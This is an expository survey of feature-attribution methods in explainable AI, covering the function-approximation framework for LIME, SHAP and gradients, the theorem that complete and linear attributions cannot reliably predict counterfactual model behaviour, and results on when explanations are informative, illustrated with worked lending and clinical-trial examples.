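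In the example, though, the approximations fail in ordinary neighbourhoods that users ask about. The tangent fails at the baseline, and KernelSHAP's model fails for a small change in one feature. For complete and linear methods, Bilodeau and colleagues locate the failure more precisely, in the exact local region of interest.

Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile until one has specified a neighbourhood, and that the best method is then the one that matches it. That method gives the best linear model for its own loss, but even this model may describe f poorly. For example, halfway between the baseline and the input, the Integrated Gradients scores imply an output of 7, but the actual output is 2.5.

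### Model recovery

If the model f is linear, an explanation could reproduce it. Han and colleagues base a test on this, which a method passes if, whenever f belongs to the interpretable class, the method returns f exactly for some distribution of its type of noise.

For the linear model 6·x₁ + 4·x₂ at (1, 2), the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the model's weights, (6, 4), and pass. The other five methods return the weights multiplied by the inputs, (6, 8), because in their losses f receives the altered input while g receives only the noise. The noise is a multiplier, and raising it from 0 to 1 moves x₂ from 0 to 2, so the weight on the multiplier is twice the weight on the feature.

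Giving g the altered input as well fixes this. Gradient times input then becomes the plain gradient, and Integrated Gradients becomes the average slope along the line, which is (8, 3) for the example function. Han and colleagues require f and g to have the same inputs, and say that LIME's use of a binary g for a continuous f is not true function approximation. By that standard, five of their eight methods approximate a continuous model only when g receives the altered input.

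Returning (6, 8) is not clearly a failure. Weights are rates, and weights times inputs are amounts. Amounts better explain how this case came to differ from the baseline, since a feature with a large weight contributes nothing if its value equals the baseline. The test favours rates because it requires an explanation to describe the model for all inputs. That requirement is a good reason to prefer rates for predicting the effects of changes, but not for dividing up a prediction.

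Methods that only keep or remove features have a more serious problem with continuous inputs. The model sin(πx) outputs 0 at both x = 1 and the baseline x = 0. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion therefore give x a score of 0, although the slope at x = 1 is about −3.1. Changing what g receives would not help, because these methods never query the model between the two values.

Han and colleagues therefore recommend SmoothGrad, C-LIME, the gradient or the repaired methods for continuous data, and LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion for binary data. Even with binary data, a baseline of zeros cannot recover the weight of a feature that is already 0, because multiplying the feature by anything leaves it at 0. Han and colleagues consider none of the eight methods suitable for features with several discrete values, such as number of dependants, and suggest designing a new method by choosing an appropriate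 type of noise.

### Three experiments

Han and colleagues tested the framework in 2022 on two tabular datasets. One, from the World Health Organization (WHO), has 2,938 records of countries between 2000 and 2015, with 20 features for predicting life expectancy. The other has 9,871 applications for home equity lines of credit (HELOC), with 24 features for predicting whether the applicant would avoid falling 90 days behind on payments. They trained four models on each dataset. One was a regression, linear for WHO and logistic for HELOC, and the others were neural networks with 3, 5 and 8 hidden layers of eight units each. They explained 100 predictions from each model.

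The first experiment compared standard software for seven of the methods (all except C-LIME) with versions built from the framework. The scores from each method's standard software were closest to those from its framework version. The gradient and SmoothGrad formed one cluster, and the other five methods formed a second. This matches the split Krishna and colleagues found between methods that return rates and methods that return amounts.

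The second experiment was the model recovery test. On the WHO regression, SmoothGrad and the gradient returned the model's weights, and the other five methods returned the weights multiplied by the inputs. The logistic regression on the HELOC data gave similar results.

The third experiment tested how well each method separated important from unimportant features. Han and colleagues altered the k features that a method ranked lowest, either by setting them to zero or by adding normal noise, and measured how much the prediction changed. Smaller changes counted as better. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best when the features were set to zero, while SmoothGrad and the gradient did best when noise was added. The pattern was similar across datasets and models, and when they altered the highest-ranked features instead.

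The type of perturbation used for evaluation therefore determined which methods scored best. This is nearly what one would expect, since each test favours methods that perturb inputs the same way it does. The result is weak evidence about which methods are better in general, but it undermines any benchmark that reports a winner without justifying its perturbations.

### Evaluating an explanation also requires a neighbourhood

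Two papers from November 2026 develop this point. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that any two of three common measures of how accurately an explanation reflects a model can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency is how far the model's output falls when only the selected features remain (smaller is better), and comprehensiveness is how far it falls when those features are deleted (larger is better). Infidelity compares the changes that an attribution predicts with the actual changes under a chosen distribution of perturbations.

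The function 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₂·x₃ from the previous section illustrates the conflict between the first two measures. Its output at (1, 1, 1) is 8. Keeping only x₁ lowers the output by 5 and keeping only x₂ lowers it by 6, so x₁ is the better one-feature explanation by sufficiency. Deleting x₁ lowers the output by 3 and deleting x₂ lowers it by 5, so x₂ is better by comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues trace such conflicts to choices that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open, including which inputs to compare. They argue that the purpose and setting of an explanation must justify these choices.

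In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) distinguishes the distribution used to fit a surrogate from the one used to judge it. The first experiment used a neural network that classifies points in a plane. Burger picked 50 points near its decision boundary and fitted a logistic model around each, using 3,000 inputs with unit normal noise. The average squared error was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 within 0.3 of the point. On average, the surrogates' error was 74% lower than that of a constant prediction over the whole neighbourhood and 26% lower close to the point.

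These surrogates were least reliable for the inputs most like the one they were supposed to explain. Only about 4% of draws from a two-dimensional normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in each dimension fall within 0.3 of its centre, so errors there have little effect on the fit or the overall score. Burger chose points near the boundary, where the network's output changes quickly, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

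A neighbourhood can also contain impossible inputs. In Burger's second experiment, adding normally distributed noise to census records produced impossible records about 73% of the time, such as ones with negative capital gains. Preserving the correlations between features did not change this rate. The rate is high because most people in the data have no capital gains or losses, and symmetric noise around zero is negative half the time.

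In the third experiment, on 250 people from the same dataset, changing the sampling procedure altered LIME's coefficients without a comparable change in how well the surrogate matched the model on held-out inputs. A good fit therefore doesn't settle which explanation to report. Burger concludes that no single neighbourhood suits every purpose. Explaining how the model treats plausible applicants may require a different neighbourhood from exploring hypothetical changes.

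### Exclusions and extensions

Han and colleagues exclude several well-known neural network methods from the framework. They exclude guided backpropagation, DeconvNet, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and FullGrad because earlier theoretical work found that their scores can be independent of the model. They exclude DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation because these methods change the rules for passing gradients back through a network, and so violate implementation invariance, which any approximation of the function itself must satisfy. Methods that report only the size of a gradient also fall outside the framework because they can't recover a negative weight.

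Sarpong and Commey's taxonomy is broad enough to cover DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and Grad-CAM. It describes methods by their value function, reference input, path, perturbation distribution and the conservation rule that governs how they pass credit back through a network. Because the taxonomy is so broad, its methods no longer share a single objective, so there is no common standard for judging how well each one works.

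Tan and colleagues note that Han and colleagues work only with raw features, such as single pixels, and extend the framework to allow image patches or the output of another network as features. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) replaces the linear model with a more flexible surrogate and measures its error on 50,000 artificial inputs within a fixed radius. A richer class of models reduces d(f, G) and so weakens the no-free-lunch theorem, but if the class is rich enough to contain f, the surrogate would be as hard to interpret as the original model.

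Tessa Han, Himabindu Lakkaraju and two co-authors have since hypothesised, but not proved, that function approximation could also unify methods that attribute a model's behaviour to its training examples or its internal components (*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). Some of these methods already fit linear models. Datamodels, for example, uses them to predict a model's output from which examples it was trained on, and COAR uses them to predict the effect of disabling components such as neurons.

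## Why complete and linear methods can fail to predict model behaviour

A refused borrower may want to know whether a higher income would lower the predicted risk of default. Suppose that income has a SHAP score of +0.2, meaning that it raised the predicted risk relative to the baseline. The borrower cannot safely infer from this score alone whether a slightly different income would change the prediction, or in which direction. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this limitation for complete and linear methods, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients, in a theorem published in *PNAS* in January 2024. Unless the user knows more about the model, a test based on the scores is not guaranteed to be more accurate than random guessing.

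### A hypothesis test for explanations

The theorem concerns counterfactual model behaviour, which is how the output would change if a feature of the input changed. The user picks a feature j and a radius δ, and asks how the model f behaves as the feature moves between xⱼ − δ and xⱼ + δ. Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a choice between two hypotheses. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature throughout this range, and the alternative that it falls.

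A test takes the attribution and returns h, the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. For example, a test that rejects whenever the attribution is below zero always returns an h of 0 or 1. Another test might ignore the attribution and flip a biased coin, so that h is the same for every model.

Two numbers describe how good a test is. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when it is false. In medicine these are usually averages over patients. Here they are guarantees, so each is the lowest value over all the models that fit the hypothesis:

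specificity = min of (1 − h) over models for which the null hypothesis is true

sensitivity = min of h over models for which the alternative is true

A perfect test scores 1 on both. A coin that rejects with probability 0.3 has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, and for any coin the two add up to 1. According to the theorem, no test based on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee more than that:

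specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Only the model is unknown, and the test may use the input, the baseline and the attribution method because these stay the same for every model.

### The premises

The first two premises are completeness and the weaker form of linearity, which applies only to models without interactions. In such a model, the two together require the score of feature j to be

fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)]

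where fⱼ is the part of the model that depends on feature j, and Xⱼ is the feature's value in a random baseline input. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, derive the same score for a function of one feature from completeness and the dummy axiom, using a single baseline. SHAP and Integrated Gradients therefore always agree on a model without interactions if they use the same baseline.

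The third premise is that the baseline extends outside the neighbourhood, as a vector of zeros, a black image or a sample of other customers usually does. If the baseline were inside, the scores could be informative. For instance, with x = 0, a radius of 1 and a baseline of 0.5, an increasing model gets a negative score and a decreasing model gets a positive one.

Some versions of SHAP choose the baseline based on the input. *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) describes one called Counterfactual SHAP, which uses a separate distribution of counterfactuals for each input. Whether the theorem applies to it depends on how far those counterfactuals are from the input. If the nearest one has an income $20,000 higher than the borrower's, and the borrower is asking about an extra $5,000, the baseline still lies outside the neighbourhood.

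The last premise is that the class of possible models includes piecewise linear functions. Neural networks with ReLU units meet this condition, but linear regression does not, because its models have the same slope everywhere.

### The proof with one feature

Let the model f have a single feature t, with x = 0, a neighbourhood from −1 to 1, and a baseline of 3. Every complete method then gives t the score f(0) − f(3).

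Two models can behave in opposite ways near an input and still get the same score. For a single feature with the input at t = 0 and the baseline at t = 3, a complete method gives a score of f(0) − f(3). One model can follow f(t) = t from −1 to 1 and then descend to 0 at t = 3, while another follows f(t) = −t over the same interval and then climbs to 0 at t = 3. Both get a score of 0. Raising f(3) to 5 changes either model's score to −5 without changing its behaviour between −1 and 1.

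The formulas are short. Let r = max(t − 1, 0), which is a single ReLU unit that stays at zero throughout the neighbourhood.

| Behaviour between −1 and 1 | Model | f(3) | Score at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | t − 1.5·r | 0 | 0 |
| Falling | −t + 1.5·r | 0 | 0 |
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rising | t + r | 5 | −5 |
| Falling | −t + 4·r | 5 | −5 |
| Flat | 2.5·r | 5 | −5 |

Any test of "rising" against "falling" rejects "rising" with some probability h(0) when the score is 0. It keeps the correct hypothesis for the first model with probability 1 − h(0), so its specificity is at most 1 − h(0). It rejects the wrong hypothesis for the second model with probability h(0), so its sensitivity is at most h(0). Specificity and sensitivity therefore add up to at most 1, which proves the theorem for this case.

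The argument still holds for a distribution of baseline inputs, as long as some of them lie outside the neighbourhood. The score is then f(0) minus the average of f over the baseline inputs. Changing the slope beyond t = 1 or below t = −1 can move that average to any value, but the change may have to be extreme. If 99% of baseline inputs are at 0 and 1% are at 3, the rising model needs f(3) = 500 to get a score of −5. A baseline that rarely leaves the neighbourhood therefore offers some protection if the user knows that the model's output never gets that large.

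### From one feature to many

Linearity extends the proof to any number of features. Suppose two versions of a lending model without interactions differ only in the function for income, with one using the first model in the table and the other using the second. By linearity, income gets the score it would get alone, which is 0 in both versions, and every other feature keeps its score. A user therefore can't tell the versions apart even from the full list of scores. Their predictions for this applicant and for the baseline are also the same.

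Interactions play no part in this failure, although earlier sections traced most of the disagreement between methods to how they divide interactions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree on every model in the table, yet their shared score does not distinguish rising from falling, so agreement between methods does not guarantee that their scores are reliable. Comparing or averaging the two scores adds no information because they are identical.

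The theorem is consistent with Bordt and von Luxburg's result that interventional SHAP recovers the parts of a model without interactions, apart from constants. At one input, the score gives the height of a feature's curve relative to its average, while the theorem concerns the shape of the curve around that point. Scores at two nearby inputs would reveal some of that shape. For the first model in the table, the score at 0.5 minus the score at 0 is 0.5, which equals f(0.5) − f(0) because the baseline term cancels. Running the model at both inputs would give the same difference more directly.

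### Recourse and spurious features

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common uses of attributions. The first is recourse, where a person wants to know which way to change a feature to get a better decision. Suppose t is the change in an applicant's income from its current level, in units of 10,000 dollars, and the output measures risk. Earning slightly more raises the risk under the first model in the table and lowers it under the second. Advice based on the score would be the same for both applicants, so it would be wrong for one of them.

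The second use is finding spurious features, such as a watermark that an image classifier relies on. The null hypothesis is that the output stays constant as the feature changes near this input, and the alternative is that the output varies noticeably. The models in the table show that we can't infer sensitivity near the input from a score of −5, or insensitivity from a score of 0. The last model scores −5 but is flat near the input, while the first two score 0 but respond to the feature.

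In a related result, Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that no complete method can satisfy a local version of the dummy axiom. The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for unused features, and the local version extends this to features that have no effect within some distance of the input. For example, a model could output 1 if x₁ is at least 0 and 0 otherwise, with a baseline where x₁ is negative. At x₁ = 10, no small change to any feature affects the output, so the local axiom would give every feature a score of zero. But completeness requires the scores to add up to 1, so a complete method must credit some feature that has no effect nearby.

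### Small changes and the gradient

The gradient avoids this problem because it does not depend on the baseline. At t = 0, it is 1 for the rising models in the table, −1 for the falling ones and 0 for the flat ones, regardless of their value at t = 3. If the changes of interest are small enough, the sign of a non-zero gradient gives the right direction for any smooth model. Bilodeau and colleagues use this contrast to show that a simpler method can succeed where more elaborate ones fail.

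How small a change must be for the gradient to predict its effect depends on the model. The function t − 2·max(t − 0.1, 0) has a gradient of 1 at t = 0, but the function starts to fall at t = 0.1 and reaches −0.8 at t = 1. The gradient would mislead a borrower considering a change of 1 unit. A feature with a gradient of 0 can also have a large effect slightly further away. The gradient is therefore reliable only if the user knows that the model is nearly linear over the distance in question.

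### Worst cases, random models and trained networks

Because sensitivity and specificity are minimums, a single pair of models can bring their sum down to 1. A test could satisfy the theorem and still be right about nearly every model that anyone trains, so the theorem alone does not show how often the scores lead to wrong conclusions.

Bilodeau and colleagues give an average-case result: when the model is random instead of chosen to defeat the test, the sign of the attribution is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. Their proof leaves out the mean of the baseline, so the result holds only for baselines that average zero.

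A similar calculation for the one-feature example gives an idea of where such numbers come from. Let the slope be a between 0 and 1, and b between 1 and the baseline at 3, where a and b are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0. The score is −(a + 2b). A user who remembers that the baseline lies above the input would take a negative score to mean that the model is rising. This is wrong whenever a and a + 2b have opposite signs, which happens 35% of the time. The error rate depends on how far the baseline is from the neighbourhood:

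| Baseline | Share of models with the wrong sign |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 35% |
| 10 | 46% |

In a real model, the slopes are unlikely to be independent. If extra income lowers the risk of default for this applicant, it probably also does so at somewhat higher incomes. With a correlation of 0.5 between a and b, the error rate for a baseline of 3 falls from 35% to 23%. Average-case results therefore depend heavily on which models one considers typical, and we can only learn by experiment which models training produces.

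In experiments first released in 2022, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested how well SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores predicted whether a network's output rose or fell with a feature (recourse) and whether it varied with the feature at all (spurious features). On a wine-quality dataset (recourse) and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs (spurious features), for instance, sensitivity and specificity were close to what random guessing can achieve. Some tests were right more than half the time, but only because one answer was more common than the other, and random guessing could do equally well.

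These experiments measure typical performance on trained networks, so they partly answer the worst-case objection. But the recourse results are weaker evidence than they look, because the test used the raw score and ignored whether the feature was above or below its baseline. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the SHAP score of feature i in a linear model as βᵢ·(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the coefficient and μᵢ is the average. If the coefficient is 3 and the average is 0, the score is 6 at xᵢ = 2 and −6 at xᵢ = −2, although the output rises with the feature in both cases. A test that uses only the sign of the score would therefore be close to random guessing even for a linear model.

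A more careful user would divide the score by xᵢ − μᵢ, which recovers the coefficient of a linear model exactly. The theorem also covers this kind of test, but the recourse experiment does not show how well the test would work on trained networks. This criticism applies less to the spurious-feature experiment, because the size of a score matters more there than its sign.

### Simpler models

Another objection is that the theorem applies only to unusually complicated models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proposes networks that explain themselves through groups of features, describes the theorem as showing that linear models cannot capture functions with many linear pieces. It calls this unsurprising, and presents its own impossibility result for a single group of correlated features as more surprising because the functions are simpler.

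The description does not fit the proof. The first model in the table has two linear pieces, one of which lies entirely outside the neighbourhood. Even for a distribution of baselines, two pieces outside the neighbourhood are enough, one on each side. A ReLU network with three hidden units can represent any model in the table. These models are all linear inside the neighbourhood, so a linear explanation could describe them perfectly there. The scores fail because they depend on the output at the baseline, which need not be related to the slope at the input.

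Limiting a model's curvature restricts the scores that a complete and linear method can give it. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that if such a method also satisfies the dummy axiom, its scores equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If each feature lies between 0 and 1 and similar models get similar scores, the remainder is at most L·d·M/2, where L measures how much the scores can change when the model changes, d is the number of features, and M is the model's greatest curvature.

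With one feature, a Taylor expansion gives a sharper bound. If the baseline is 3 units away, the remainder is at most 4.5·M. If the slope at the input is 1, the gradient part of the score is −3, so the score's sign is reliable if M is below 2/3. The models in the table bend abruptly at t = 1, where their curvature is unbounded.

The objection therefore succeeds if a user can show that the model is nearly linear between the input and the baseline. High accuracy does not show this, and neither does passing a completeness check. Sarpong and Commey call that check trivial for methods that satisfy completeness by design, and all six models in the table would pass it.

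### The question that SHAP does answer

Defenders of SHAP can reply that it was never meant to predict the effect of changing a feature. This is partly right. The score of −5 in the table is correct, because the output is 5 lower at the input than at the baseline and the only feature accounts for the whole difference. The theorem does not show any error in this calculation. Someone who wants to know how an applicant's risk came to differ from a reference applicant's can use the scores.

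The reply is a weaker defence of how people use attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues quote the inventors of Integrated Gradients, who wrote that it "can be used for accounting the contributions of each feature". This is true in the strict sense that the method divides up a difference in outputs among the features. But many readers will expect the output to change if a feature with a large contribution changes, and will expect a feature with no contribution to be safe to ignore.

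This matters in clinical trials, for example, where strict eligibility criteria exclude many people who might benefit. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports that eight in ten patients with one type of advanced lung cancer did not qualify for drug trials. The tool Trial Pathfinder uses health records to imitate past trials under different criteria. As *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* explains, it gives each criterion a Shapley value, which is the criterion's average effect on the hazard ratio over all combinations of the other criteria. The hazard ratio compares the death rate of treated patients with that of the control group, so lower is better. Many common criteria had little effect by this measure.

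It would be a mistake to conclude from a Shapley value near zero that dropping the criterion from the actual trial would leave the hazard ratio unchanged. Suppose that a trial has two criteria, A and B, with these invented hazard ratios:

| Criteria in force | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 |
| A only | 0.75 |
| B only | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.75 |

Adding A first lowers the hazard ratio by 0.05, and adding it after B raises the ratio by 0.05, so the Shapley value of A is 0. But a trial that uses both criteria would improve its hazard ratio from 0.75 to 0.70 by dropping A. The Shapley value does not reflect this improvement because it also averages in the effect of adding A without B, which the trial's designers are not considering.

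The theorem does not formally cover this case, since a criterion is either on or off and has no nearby values. The failure here also comes from an interaction, which the theorem's examples don't have. Still, the mistake in both cases is to treat an average or a difference from a distant baseline as the effect of one particular change. The remedy is also similar. The designers can find the effect of dropping A by comparing the hazard ratios with and without it, both of which an exact Shapley calculation already includes.

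### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues propose running the model on the changes that matter, although *Sum-of-Parts* also criticises the theorem for offering no way forward. If a borrower wants to know whether an extra 5,000 dollars of income would lower the predicted risk, the lender can enter the higher income and check the new prediction. This takes one query beyond the original prediction and requires no baseline.

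Checking a whole neighbourhood takes more queries. To find out whether a feature has any effect there, a user can run the model at n random points and report an effect if any output differs from f(x). A flat model never produces a difference, so the specificity is 1. Sensitivity requires an assumption, because a model could be flat everywhere except in a tiny gap between the queries. Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the output changes by at most L per unit of the feature. For effects of size ε, they give the sensitivity as

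1 − (1 − 2ε / (L·δ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, this formula gives a sensitivity above 95% for 14 queries. That is too optimistic if the effect can occur at the edge of the neighbourhood. If a model's output is flat from −1 to 0.9 and then rises to 0.1 at t = 1, it differs from f(0) on only 5% of the neighbourhood. Reaching 95% sensitivity for such a model takes 59 random queries.

Evenly spaced queries work better than random ones here. If the user runs the model at −1, −0.8, −0.6 and so on up to 1, every point in the neighbourhood is within 0.1 of a query. Any effect larger than 0.1 then shows up in at least one of the 11 outputs, so the sensitivity for such effects is 1.

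The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues give 20,000 queries as an example, but their formula gives a sensitivity of only about 88% for that number. If the effect occurs only in a corner of the neighbourhood, the user needs 2^p times as many queries for p features, or about a thousand times as many for ten. An even grid with 11 values for each of ten features would have about 26 billion points.

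The limit L can also be hard to establish. A decision tree's output changes in jumps, so it has no such limit, although for a single tree one can list the thresholds and test a value on each side of them. For a large neural network, a guaranteed limit may be far above the actual slopes, which would lead to more queries than necessary. Direct queries are therefore most useful for specific questions about one or two features. People seeking recourse usually have such questions, because they can change only some features, and only in some ways.

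### Why dropping an axiom is not enough

The theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores of complete and linear methods. As Taimeskhanov and Garreau describe it, under very general assumptions about the model, even a large positive score does not establish that a feature is important for the prediction. Some later papers misstate the theorem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), for example, write in *The Attribution Impossibility* that Bilodeau and colleagues prove that completeness and linearity "cannot coexist", but SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

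Giving up completeness or linearity is not enough to solve the problem. Occlusion is not complete, but for a model without interactions it gives exactly the same scores as SHAP with the same baseline. Every rising model in the table still has a falling counterpart with the same score, so the proof applies to occlusion unchanged. Sarpong and Commey treat the result as a choice of which axioms to retain, which is closer to the truth but suggests that a method could solve the problem by dropping completeness or linearity.

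The proof uses completeness only to show that the score of a one-feature model is its output at the input minus its average output on the baseline. Any method that gives this score has the same limitation, however it handles interactions between features. The gradient avoids this limitation for very small changes because it uses the model's slope at the input, and direct queries avoid it because they use outputs from inside the neighbourhood.

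## When an explanation rules anything out about the model

For small enough changes, a gradient shows which way a model's output will move, but whether 5,000 dollars of extra income is small enough depends on the model. A borrower usually sees only a prediction and an explanation, so the conclusions they can draw depend on what else they know. Günther and colleagues prove that common kinds of explanation add nothing to that knowledge, in a sense they define precisely, if the model could be arbitrarily complicated. These explanations become informative once the recipient knows a suitable limit on the model's complexity. Unlike the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, these results also cover gradients, rules and counterfactuals, and don't assume any particular question about the model.

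### What counts as informative

Suppose the recipient knows that the model f belongs to some class F, such as linear functions or decision trees with at most three levels of splits. Learning the prediction at an input x₀ narrows the class to the models that agree with it:

F_predict = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) }

Learning the explanation E narrows it again:

F_explain = { g in F_predict : E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀) }

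Some methods allow several valid explanations of one prediction. F_explain then contains the models for which the given explanation is valid.

An explanation is non-trivial if it rules out at least one model in F_predict. If a developer makes up a plausible reason without looking at the model, the explanation is trivial, because the developer could give the same reason for any model. Repeating the prediction is also trivial, although it is perfectly faithful to the model.

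An informative explanation must also rule out some behaviour on other inputs. It is informative if, for n inputs drawn at random from the data, there is a nonzero probability that some model in F_predict gives outputs that no model in F_explain can reproduce. The first version of the paper, from September 2025, instead compared the Rademacher complexity of the two sets of models, which measures how well they can fit random labels. The revised version keeps that comparison as a stricter criterion.

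Gradients are informative about linear models. Suppose a recipient knows that a model of two features is linear and outputs 14 at (1, 2). Its output at (2, 2) could still be anything. Once the recipient learns that the gradient is (6, 4), the only model left is 6·x₁ + 4·x₂, so the output at (2, 2) must be 20.

On decision trees with three levels of splits, gradients are non-trivial but not informative. A tree's gradient is zero except where its output jumps, so a gradient of zero at age 34 rules out only trees that split at exactly 34. Moving that split to 34.001 produces a tree that isn't ruled out and almost certainly gives the same outputs for every applicant in a random sample.

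### Which limits make a difference

Two of the explanations that Günther and colleagues study, anchors and counterfactuals, are not attributions. An anchor is a rule that covers the input, such as "income below 30,000 and loan above 10,000". Its precision is the share of covered cases that get the same decision as the input, and a perfect anchor has a precision of 100%. A counterfactual is an input that gets the opposite decision, though not necessarily the closest one.

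| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with a known limit on the slope; polynomials of any degree | Linear functions; functions with known limits on the slope and on how fast it changes; polynomials with known limits on degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth; additive models built from such trees | Trees up to a known depth |
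| Imperfect anchor | Trees of any depth | Trees up to a known depth |
| Perfect anchor | | Trees of any depth |
| Any counterfactual | Trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions | Trees up to a known depth; functions with a known limit on the slope |
| Closest counterfactual | | Trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions |

The proof for gradients changes the model only in a tiny region around x₀ that contains none of the sampled inputs. Inside that region, the model can have any gradient. Limiting the slope does not prevent this, because a ripple too small to notice can still make the gradient misleading. For example, the ripple sin(k·s·t)/k has slope s at t = 0 however large k is, but its height is at most 1/k. For the same reason, gradients are not informative for functions that stay within a small distance of a straight line but may wiggle around it.

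An imperfect anchor fails because it doesn't show where the exceptions are. If 5% of the covered cases get a different decision, a deep enough tree can place any finite set of applicants among the exceptions by giving each one a tiny region. But a tree of known depth has too few regions to do this for every set.

For counterfactuals, a limit on the slope is enough if the recipient also learns the score. Suppose a lender approves applicants with scores above 0, an income of 45,000 dollars would give a score of 0.2, and the score changes by at most 0.1 per 1,000 dollars. Every income less than 2,000 dollars from 45,000 must then also lead to approval, if nothing else changes. The closest counterfactual needs no such limit, because it guarantees that no input nearer to the original gets a different decision. In practice, algorithms search for a close counterfactual but rarely guarantee the closest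 one. Finding the smallest change to a single feature that alters the decision is not enough for complex models, because this search does not test inputs that differ in several features at once.

### SHAP on deep trees

SHAP depends on the model's outputs across much of the input space, so a small change to the model around x₀ can't reproduce a given set of scores. The proof relies on interventional SHAP depending only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with x₀. If the features are continuous, a random sample almost never contains such an input.

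A tree of unlimited depth can therefore keep the outputs that SHAP uses and assign any output to a tiny box around each sampled input. This can change the average output, which then has to be corrected elsewhere in the tree. For example, if the boxes around 100 applicants together contain 1% of the population and the output rises by 1 in each, the average rises by 0.01. Lowering the output by 0.05 in a region with 20% of the population restores the original average. The new tree has the same prediction and SHAP scores at x₀ as the original, whatever outputs it gives the 100 applicants.

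The correction in the proof relies on outputs being able to take any value, but a probability must lie between 0 and 1. If a model predicts 1 for one person and the SHAP scores add up to 0, the average output is also 1, so the model must output 1 for practically everyone, and SHAP is highly informative. If the average is strictly between 0 and 1, a small adjustment to the construction keeps all outputs in range, and the result still holds.

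SHAP becomes informative when the grid is known, because the model's output cannot vary within a cell to fit the scores. Suppose that a model of two features is constant on each of four equally likely cells, with outputs between −1 and 1. If it outputs 1 at x₀ and the SHAP scores add up to 1, its average output is 0, so the outputs on the other three cells must add up to −1. The explanation therefore rules out a previously possible sample with an output of 1 in each of those three cells.

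### The failure on additive models

In an additive model, each SHAP score is exactly the value of one component at x₀ minus that component's average. Even so, SHAP is not informative if the components can be trees of any depth.

If income has a score of −0.06 at 92,000 dollars, the income component there is 0.06 below its average, but it could have any value at 92,100 dollars. The explanation is exact for this applicant, but it does not restrict the model's outputs on any finite sample of other applicants. One can fit any outputs on such a sample by changing only the income component, in a tiny interval around each sampled applicant's income. A small shift over the remaining incomes then restores the average.

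### Data on a diagonal

Even on a grid, SHAP can fail if the features are strongly dependent. Günther and colleagues consider two features that are always equal, so all the data lie on the diagonal of a square. Because interventional SHAP ignores this dependence, it also runs the model on points off the diagonal, which never occur.

In this example, the features x₁ and x₂ are both low, both middling or both high, with equal probability. The data therefore lie on the diagonal of a three-by-three grid. The recipient already knows that the model's outputs average 0 over the data. If the output for an applicant with two low values is 1, that applicant's SHAP scores must add up to 1. The individual scores depend on the model's outputs off the diagonal. If these are all 0, the scores are (0.5, 0.5). If the output is 0.75 when only x₁ is low and −0.75 when only x₂ is low, the scores are (1, 0).

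These two models can agree on every case that occurs. Conversely, two models that disagree about applicants with middling or high values can have the same SHAP scores here. Without the assumption about the average, the total of the scores would reveal that average, which could rule out some outputs on real data.

### Several explanations

Günther and colleagues prove that for all the classes where an explanation of one prediction is not informative, explanations of any finite number of predictions are not informative either, with an exception for overlapping anchors. The 2025 version stated this without the exception.

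Suppose one anchor covers 10% of applicants with 90% precision, and another lies entirely inside it and covers 5% of applicants with 80% precision. Both anchors predict refusal. Each anchor's exceptions make up 1% of all applicants, so all of the first anchor's exceptions must lie inside the second. The model therefore predicts refusal for everyone in the rest of the first anchor's region, even though neither anchor has 100% precision.

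Several explanations can reveal a great deal about a model from a limited class. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) studies networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and proves that, under mild conditions on the weights, someone who can query outputs and gradients at chosen inputs can learn the whole function. The number of queries needed doesn't depend on the number of features. When an input crosses the boundary where a unit switches on, the gradient changes by that unit's contribution, so the difference between the gradients on either side gives the unit's weights up to sign.

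### Telling the recipient about a limit

A limit on the model's complexity helps only someone who knows about it. If a lender's model is linear but the borrower knows only that it is differentiable, the gradient is not informative to the borrower. The lender could solve this by stating the limit along with the explanation.

For instance, suppose the predicted risk falls by 0.02 per 1,000 dollars of extra income at the borrower's current income. If the slope changes by at most β for each further 1,000 dollars, the predicted risk after an increase of r thousand dollars is within β·r²/2 of the gradient's estimate. With β = 0.001, an extra 5,000 dollars lowers the predicted risk by 0.10, plus or minus 0.0125. With β = 0.1, the margin for the same increase is 1.25, which is more than the range of a probability, and the predicted risk is certain to fall only for increases below 400 dollars.

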